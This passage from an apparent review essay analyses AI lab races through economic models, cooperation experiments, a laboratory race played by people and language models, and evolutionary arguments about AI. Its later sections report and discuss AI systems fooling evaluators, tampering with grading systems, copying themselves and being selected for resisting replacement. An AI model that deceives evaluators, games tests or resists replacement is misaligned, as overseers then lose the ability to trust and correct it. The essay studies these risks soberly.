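| Each lab counts the harm to the others, but the contest remains | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab ignores the harm to the others | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
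| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Ending the contest while each lab still ignores the harm to the others lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, out of the 69 that a common rule would achieve. If the labs already count that harm, ending the contest lowers the chance by only 27 points. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the 69-point reduction. It is the largest cause of haste in this scenario, but its effect is so large partly because each lab ignores the others' losses.

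### What the White House accord would change

Under the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, each lab would gain as much from hurrying as before, so the accord would not slow the race.

Audits might lead labs to put more effort into safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs would speed up in response, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same share used for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

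A promise by one lab to go slowly would also achieve little. If one of the three cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

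The labs in Gan's model cannot respond to each other, however, so it leaves out the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, in which a firm waits because it expects its rival to notice and do the same. Outside auditors could support this restraint if rivals learned what they found, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

### Numbers from a scenario

Nobody has measured the strength of the contest. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then chooses the contest strength that makes this their best choice. The 7.5 is what remains after subtracting the other two parts. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as a belief that the danger is small, the calculation includes that effect in the contest's share as well.

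The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent, and the contest accounts for about 1 percentage point of that. The contest's average share of the difference drops to 44 per cent, so the harm that labs ignore becomes the larger cause. A common rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 4 per cent.

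If the risk is below about 12 per cent, impatience and ignored harm alone would push labs past the assumed pace, so competition would not be needed to explain their speed. Below about 4 per cent, even a common rule chosen by the labs would set a pace at least that fast. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard case, where both firms want to race. The risk could plausibly be below 12 per cent, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are between 5 and 10 per cent. However, Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

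If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes the assumed pace stable, and at the original strength labs would race even harder. Doubling the period to 36 months changes little.

Much also depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this either. If it were a quarter less productive than the scenario assumes, racing labs would put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89 per cent. If it produced nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Fudenberg and Koh avoid the problem by assuming that the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed.

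### What a single developer would still get wrong

If the three labs merged, there would be no contest and no other labs to harm. In Gan's scenario the merged lab would choose the same pace as under a common rule, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. An enforced agreement could achieve the same without a merger, but it would raise questions of competition law. Gan suggests the law should treat agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements about prices.

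Either solution would leave foreign rivals free to continue. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need roughly 12 months to catch up. If the common rule can delay AI by no more than that, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent rather than 6 per cent.

*Racing to Ruin* gives less reason to expect much from a merger. In its model, a firm without competition keeps developing until the hazard equals the proportional growth in profit from going further. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, an ordinary product market, better technology lowers production costs. With a constant hazard, a firm whose rival never develops anything stops at 0.51 on their scale, and two competing firms stop at 0.59 at the latest. The chance of disaster is then about 23 per cent for the single firm and at most 25 per cent for the competitors. Ending the competition helps so little partly because waiting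 does not make the technology safer in this model, whereas in Gan's the time gained goes into safety research.

A single developer would still be impatient and would still ignore harm to the public. Suppose the developer would lose 1 in a disaster and everyone else would lose 9, and only the developer loses anything by waiting. The developer would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, but for society as a whole 0.025 per cent would be enough. Delay can also hurt outsiders, such as patients waiting for a new medicine, so the best pace for the public could be slower or faster than the developer's. Gan's model leaves out both effects on the public and includes only harm to other labs.

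Liability helps only with accidents that a developer would survive and could pay for. To prevent catastrophes that would also destroy the developer, a government would have to set limits beforehand.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping existential risk at 1 per cent per company per month. In a companion paper, Gan examines a similar cap for one lab, combined with a maximum delay of 12 months. The lab can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. One way is to put all computing power into safety first and then follow the original development path. At the lowest productivity at which this method works, an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

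### Firms that disagree about the danger

In both papers the firms know the hazard and agree about it, but real experts do not. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by researchers at the Institute for Progress think tank, accepts that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation but finds it less clear that this will create severe risks.

Disagreement about the hazard could undo the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh hope for. In their example, firms pace only if the effective hazard is at least 0.5, and racing remains a firm's best reply to a racing rival up to a hazard of 1. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9. The optimistic firm races whatever its rival does. The worried firm expects this and does best to race too, although it would have paced with a partner that shared its view.

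Polborn (2025) finds, more generally, that competitors that value winning differently all end up taking the same amount of risk, and that whether this amount is stable depends only on the most reckless of them. If that holds for AI, new evidence of danger will slow the race only when it convinces the least worried developer.

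## Experiments on cooperation under competition

Formal models assume what developers want and calculate how they would act. Experimenters instead fix the payoffs and record what people choose. Most subjects are students or online volunteers playing for small sums, but the results show how closely real people resemble the selfish players in the models.

### Cooperating if others do

The standard test is the public goods game. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports one played by 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, worth real money, and could keep them or put some into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whether or not they had contributed. A contributed token was therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the giver.

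If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A free rider among three full contributors gets 44, and a lone contributor gets 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players, and someone who cares only about money contributes nothing.

The students played once, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, one randomly chosen student's table then determined that student's real contribution. Thirteen students, about 30 per cent, entered zero throughout. Twenty-two, or half, gave more when the others gave more, and Fischbacher and colleagues call them conditional cooperators. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered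 them. The last three fitted none of these types.

Half of the students treated a prisoner's dilemma as if it were an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. Hassabis and Amodei expressed similar preferences about slowing down, but the students had money at stake when they answered.

Most of the 22 conditional cooperators wanted to give somewhat less than the others' average. Only four matched the others exactly, and 12 per cent of the group's table entries were above the average. If everyone gives nine tenths of the previous round's average, contributions fall from 10 tokens to below 4 in nine rounds. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) argues that this preference causes the decline in contributions that experimenters regularly see in repeated games. If AI labs each aimed to be slightly less careful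 than their rivals, their level of care would fall in the same way, even with no free riders among them.

### Punishing free riders

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used the same payoffs with 112 students, who played ten rounds with a punishment option and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups at random after every round. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce another member's earnings. Each punishment point removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

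| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that changed every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When players could punish one another, contributions tripled in the changing groups and more than doubled in the fixed ones. If everyone were selfish and knew it, the option to punish would have changed nothing, because punishing costs money and brings the punisher no gain. In the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players gave all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it.

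Players punished low contributors harshly. In the fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two thirds of their earnings for that round. The threat of punishment alone also raised contributions. When players started without the option to punish and got it later, contributions jumped in the first round it was available, before anyone had used it.

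A conditional cooperator who cannot punish free riders can respond to them only by contributing less, which also hurts the other cooperators. AI developers are mostly in this position. A lab cannot see how carefully its rivals test their models, and it has no cheap way to take away part of their revenue. A government could fine them, although fines can make them less willing to cooperate voluntarily.

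### Paying to avert a shared loss

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and co-authors designed a game in which players contribute to avoid a disaster, rather than to create a benefit as in public goods games. They had climate change in mind. Thirty groups of six students took part, and each student started with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the group collected 120 euros in total, an average of 20 each, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, there was a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the group, that the players would lose everything they had kept. They knew the probability from the start.

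| Risk of loss if the group missed the target | Groups that reached the target | Expected money per player if everyone paid 20 euros | Expected money per player if nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 20 euros | 4 euros |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | 20 euros | 36 euros |

At a risk of 10 per cent, groups did better on average by keeping their money, so those that missed the target were not failing to cooperate. They were like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that both prefer to race when the hazard is low. At 90 per cent, paying was clearly better for everyone, and if the other five players each paid 20 euros, the sixth did best to pay too. Yet half of the groups missed the target, most of them narrowly. A shared hazard can therefore make selfish people contribute, but a very high and openly stated risk doesn't guarantee that they will contribute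 enough.

The students also knew exactly how much was needed. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which fear of crossing a known danger threshold made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about how bad the consequences would be did little to reduce cooperation. But when players did not know where the threshold was, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed. Unlike real AI developers, Fudenberg and Koh's firms know where their safety threshold is.

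### Does competition make people less moral?

The games described so far test whether people make sacrifices for a group, but competition might also change what they are willing to do to others. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in 2013 with several hundred participants and laboratory mice that, according to BioEdge, were surplus to research needs. People who decided alone could take 20 euros for participating and let a healthy young mouse live, or take 10 euros more and have it killed, according to the instructions quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013).

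Other participants traded, either in pairs or in a larger market. In each pair, a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. The larger market had several buyers and sellers. About 46 per cent of those who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros. Among sellers, about 72 per cent accepted it for that amount or less when there was one buyer, and 76 per cent did so in the larger market. The price of a mouse's life also fell steeply in the larger market, according to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013).

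In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Falk suggests that large markets offer people the excuse that "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." A developer can use the same excuse for building a dangerous system. However, the largest increase in participants' willingness to let a mouse die for money came with just one buyer and one seller, who had no competitors and could each have saved the mouse by refusing to trade. Adding competitors raised the share who were willing by only about 4 percentage points. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about bargaining than about competition.

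Even the effect of the market is disputed. People who decided alone chose only once, while the traders had repeated opportunities, so repetition may have weakened the traders' scruples. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, reject the conclusion that markets erode moral values as unfounded and argue that the results support the opposite one.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested competition directly in a much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams around the world to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each, and half the people in each experiment faced competition.

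The designs varied widely. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10 pence for each. Those in the competitive version could earn another 70 pence by reporting more than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured how much participants exaggerated. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won 10 pounds. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

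Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was −0.086 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The true average effect could plausibly be anywhere between −0.144 and −0.027. In four designs, different shares of participants dropped out of the two conditions, which may exaggerate the effect. Without those designs, it is −0.066.

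The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Seven designs showed at least suggestive evidence of harm, two showed evidence of improvement, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. One experiment of this size could easily give the wrong impression of the average, and so could the mouse experiment.

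In 26 of the designs, bad behaviour could help a participant win, while in the other 19 it had no effect on the contest. If competition did harm only by rewarding bad behaviour, the first group should show more of it. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference, but they had too few designs to detect a modest one. The results therefore do not show whether competition encourages bad behaviour only by rewarding it or also in other ways.

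One team offers a possible reason for the small average. Its participants competed in a number-guessing game and then had a chance to be dishonest. According to Medical Xpress (2023), losers became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34, while winners did not change. The team had not planned this comparison, and as of 2023 nobody had repeated it. If the finding is confirmed, the danger would come from developers who are losing rather than from competition in general.

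### A laboratory AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 paper by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests that possibility in a setting closer to AI development. Each of the 340 online volunteers who completed the experiment played a company in a race against one other participant and chose between two moves, Safe and Unsafe, in every round.

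A Safe move advanced the player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the moves differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and tied players shared the prize.

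A winner or tied player, but not a loser, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of their moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one kind of move throughout.

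| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the table shows an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. But players could also change their moves between rounds. One Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and at a maximum of 60 per cent it carries a risk of less than 7 per cent. Domingos and Han therefore find that always playing Safe is never stable.

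From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. A winner who played Unsafe at the average rate in the 90 per cent version had about an even chance of losing everything. Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version, which Domingos and Han added later.

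The clearest other pattern they found was that players tended to follow their rivals. Suppose a player has just played Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either move next. In their fullest analysis, they estimate that an Unsafe move by the rival raises the player's chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. This resembles the conditional cooperation in public goods games, although here players copied Unsafe moves as well as Safe ones.

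Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which could explain part of the pattern. In a preplanned analysis that allows for such differences, the estimated chance is only about 57 per cent, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler analysis finds no tendency for players who are behind to take more risks. Still, the result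 after Safe play and the dishonesty of losers in the guessing game make the idea worth testing properly, for example by placing some players behind at random.

A player who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings and could not harm outsiders. Playing Safe was therefore mostly a matter of prudence, so the experiment does not test whether people will give something up for others. The loser was also exempt from the setback, whereas a lab that loses the real race could still suffer from a disaster the winner caused. In the 90 per cent version, a player facing an Unsafe rival could do best by deliberately staying half a step behind, which would make little sense if both players shared the risk.

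### Language models in the players' place

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race, each against copies of itself. To see what guided the players, the researchers trained a program to predict each move from the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. They measured how heavily the program relied on each. The table shows the results for people and six of the models.

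| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Reliance on the rival's last move | Reliance on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

Under identical rules and payoffs, play ranged from mostly safe to mostly unsafe. On average, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended far less on its rival's. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy that made the same moves, so Claude Opus 5 only appears to follow its rival.

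People also differed more from one another than most models did from game to game. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, human players appeared in all eleven groups, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

The researchers also changed models' behaviour with a short description of the executive of the model's company. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one increased Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' choices in a gambling task before the race barely predicted how they would play.

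Formal models often predict more danger when more competitors enter a race. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, though adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and expected earnings only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but a low rate of Unsafe moves in this game is weak evidence that a model would be careful elsewhere.

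### From volunteers to company leaders

An experiment with a 2-pound prize cannot show what people would do with billions at stake. They might think harder about the danger, or they might find the prize too large to give up. Real developers could also find it easier to cooperate than most of the participants did, because there are only a few leading labs, they know one another, and they compete for years. Even without punishment, players in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave twice as much as those whose groups kept changing, though contributions in the fixed groups still fell to about 3 tokens by the end.

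The experimenters assigned roles at random, but boards and investors choose company leaders and can replace them. If boards and investors prefer competitive people, conditional cooperators may be rarer among chief executives than among students in Zurich. A chief executive who delays a release also costs investors money, while the students gave up only their own.

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of selection with a version of the game about averting a shared loss. Groups elected representatives to decide for them and could vote them out after each game. Selfish players won election more often, but the fairer players then contributed more and made up for almost all of what the selfish ones withheld. Players can compensate like this when the group needs only a total sum of money, but a careful AI lab cannot make up in the same way for a careless one whose mistakes endanger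 everyone.

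## The argument from natural selection

If boards prefer competitive people, an industry can end up with selfish leaders even though most people would rather cooperate. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to AI systems and to the companies and armies that use them. He argued that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans, and selfish systems over considerate ones, even if many developers mean well.

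In this argument, "selfish" describes anything that spreads its own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A system that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed is selfish in this sense, even if it has no concept of a person.

### Hendrycks's premises

Evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI systems meet all three. AI systems differ in their abilities, goals and safeguards. Developers keep much of a successful system in the next version, and rivals copy successful systems. Customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

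Small advantages compound over generations. A design that spreads 10 per cent faster than the rest in each generation can grow from 1 per cent of all systems to more than half in 50 generations. Hendrycks expects that AI generations could eventually take only minutes.

Competing companies and armed forces want AI systems that achieve the most with the least supervision, and this affects which systems spread. A firm whose staff check every decision is slower than one whose staff don't, so firms gradually give up the checks. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war without them. They might well accept the risk, and so might their enemies.

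Hendrycks then argues that this competition rewards selfish traits. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. A system that its owners cannot easily replace will outlast one that they can. Organisations face the same pressure, since a business that can deceive regulators without getting caught has an advantage over an honest one.

Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them proves little by itself. Hendrycks's examples include web browsers, which have evolved for decades without becoming dangerous. The conclusion therefore depends on the claims about competition and selfish traits.

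### Breeding or blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models for a chance to reproduce. Undirected selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks wrongly extends that result to a process people direct.

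Breeding AI doesn't guarantee that it will be safe, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal machines. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a more optimistic prediction, that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive and eager to please. But an AI that flatters its users can still harm them or help them harm others.

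Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied that if developers have to choose the most competitive system to stay in business, they choose what the market would have selected anyway. The dispute therefore depends on how far developers can hold back under competitive pressure. The evolutionary argument cannot settle that question, because making it requires assuming an answer.

Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became safer under competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished failures. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. AI can also endanger bystanders, who cannot choose a safer system the way passengers can choose a safer airline.

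People who select AI systems may also fail to notice which traits they are selecting for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic faults. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could lead to evolution outside human control. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), takes that danger seriously but thinks it is further off than they suggest. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection currently takes place during training, though competition among released systems could become more important.

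### Models and an artificial market

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments where biologists and economists would use a formal model. Such models now exist.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each one gets. A system might design worse successors, so progress is not automatic. But if success has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of starting a line of copies of itself, the most successful designs within reach eventually take over.

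Suppose two systems are equally capable, but one also fools its evaluators into thinking it is better. The deceptive system gets more computing power, so later systems become both capable and deceptive. Harris suggests relying on objective tests rather than human judgement. However, AI systems can attack tests too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

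Lo and Zhao's own model shows how helpfulness could spread. An AI system that helps people makes them better able to support AI in general, so unhelpful systems can free ride. Helpfulness therefore gives a system an advantage only if people reward the helpful systems in particular. In the model, they can do so after a failure that hits many copies of a system at once, by choosing which ones to restore.

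For example, suppose that in a normal generation unhelpful systems double in number, while helpful ones, which spend some of their resources on people, grow by half. In one generation in five, a failure occurs instead, and people restore 80 per cent of the helpful systems and 10 per cent of the unhelpful ones. Over five generations the helpful systems multiply by 4.05 and the unhelpful ones by 1.6. If people cannot tell them apart and restore 45 per cent of each, the factors are about 2.3 and 7.2. These numbers are invented, but Lo and Zhao likewise find that selection favours completely unhelpful systems when people judge too inaccurately, or when AI systems can restore themselves well enough. People may also leave the judging to others, because everyone shares the benefit.

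Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection experimentally. Twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. An agent earned 100 units for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or small piece of text, that they wrote. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were copied, with changes, from one of the five most profitable agents.

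| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though none of its rules were about accuracy. Agents that wrote less saved money but made more mistakes. When replacement was random, accuracy tended to rise, so the changes to the instructions do not explain the collapse.

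The agents never learned the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have acted out of greed. Safety work could disappear from an industry in the same way if it costs money and nobody pays for it. The experiment exaggerates the danger for arithmetic, because real customers would soon stop paying for wrong answers. But customers would find it harder to notice that a lab had skipped a safety test.

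### When helping others pays

Cooperation is common in nature, so evolution gives no general reason to assume selfishness. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes the biologist Martin Nowak's five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve: kinship, repeated meetings, reputation, clusters of cooperators and competition between groups.

William Hamilton explained help among relatives in 1964. His rule, as *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* presents it, is that selection favours a costly act if

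*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their genetic relatedness. Costs and benefits count in terms of reproductive success. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, relatedness must exceed one third. Full siblings, at one half, pass this test, but half-siblings, at one quarter, do not. Sterile worker ants can spread their genes by helping their relative, the queen.

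Kin selection offers people little protection from AI. Hendrycks argues that AI systems would have far more in common with one another than with humans, so kin selection would make them favour other AI systems. Kinship also gives the staff of rival labs little reason to cooperate, since they are not close relatives.

In 1971, Robert Trivers proposed reciprocity as an explanation for cooperation between unrelated individuals. *Evolution of Cooperation* summarises his idea that helping a stranger can benefit the helper if the stranger later returns the favour. Suppose two players decide in each round whether to help each other, and the chance of another round is always *w*. Suppose also that each player helps until the other refuses, and then never helps again.

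Two such players each gain *b* − *c* per round, for an expected total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A player who refuses from the start gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the chance of another round must exceed one third for helping to be the better choice. If the chance is one half, helping brings an expected payoff of 4 and refusing brings 3. If it is one fifth, helping brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 from refusing. When the chance exceeds one third, the players are in an assurance game, so each still has to trust the other to help.

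### A prize that ends the game

A decisive prize makes another round less likely, so the loser may never be able to retaliate. Suppose two labs would otherwise have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again. If the chance that one of them wins for good in a given round exceeds 63 per cent, the chance of another round drops below one third.

The prize also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose that refusing to cooperate raises a lab's expected winnings from the prize by *P*. Cooperation is then better only if

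(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b* + *P*.

If the cost and benefit stay the same but *P* is 17, the chance of another round must exceed 90 per cent instead of one third. If *P* is 97, it must exceed 98 per cent. In Han and colleagues' simulations, conditional safety similarly worked in very long races but not in short ones.

Nobody knows whether AI development has such a prize. So far labs have released one model after another, and those that fell behind could try again. But a lab that expects the next model to settle the competition has little reason to preserve its rivals' trust, even if it is mistaken.

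### Competition between groups

In 2007, David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson defended the idea that selection also acts on groups. Selfish individuals do better than altruists within each group, but groups with many altruists do better than groups with few. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* likewise describes group selection as competition on two levels.

Altruism can decline within every group and still spread overall. In an invented example, each individual has one offspring, plus up to two more depending on the share of altruists in the group. Altruists have 0.2 fewer offspring than selfish members of the same group.

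| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per selfish individual | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 192 of 244 (79%) | 24 of 136 (18%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

The gain does not last if the groups stay separate, because selfish individuals keep becoming more common within each one. For it to last, groups must regularly mix and form again, or successful groups must replace the others. George Williams argued in 1966 that this process is usually too weak to matter, since individuals die and reproduce much faster than groups do.

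Other biologists accept the arithmetic but regard it as kin selection in different words. In the example, about 68 per cent of an altruist's neighbours are altruists, compared with 32 per cent of a selfish individual's. The difference, 0.36, serves as the relatedness, *r*, in Hamilton's rule. Each altruist gives the group a benefit, *b*, of 2 at a cost of 0.2, so *rb* is 0.72, well above the cost. On this view, altruism spreads because its benefits go mainly to other altruists.

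Either version of the argument is incomplete when applied to AI. A group of careful labs might do better than a group of careless ones if its members had fewer accidents and won more customers. But if one careless lab can cause a disaster for everyone, the careful group is no better able to avoid it. Selection also requires a more careful population to survive and replace the losers, which could not happen after a disaster that ended humanity.

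### Does the market select firms?

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive if they make a profit, whether through skill or luck and regardless of their owners' intentions, and that other firms imitate the successful ones. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms seldom last unless they behave roughly as profit maximisers would, so economists could treat the survivors as if they maximised profit. If that is right, a lab that gives up profit for safety will shrink or disappear, whatever its founders wanted.

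Sidney Winter, another economist, examined in the 1960s what such selection would require. A successful firm has to keep behaving in the way that made it successful and use its profits to grow. Conditions must stay stable long enough for better firms to displace worse ones. Even then, markets can select only among policies that firms have tried, so the survivors may be far from maximising profit.

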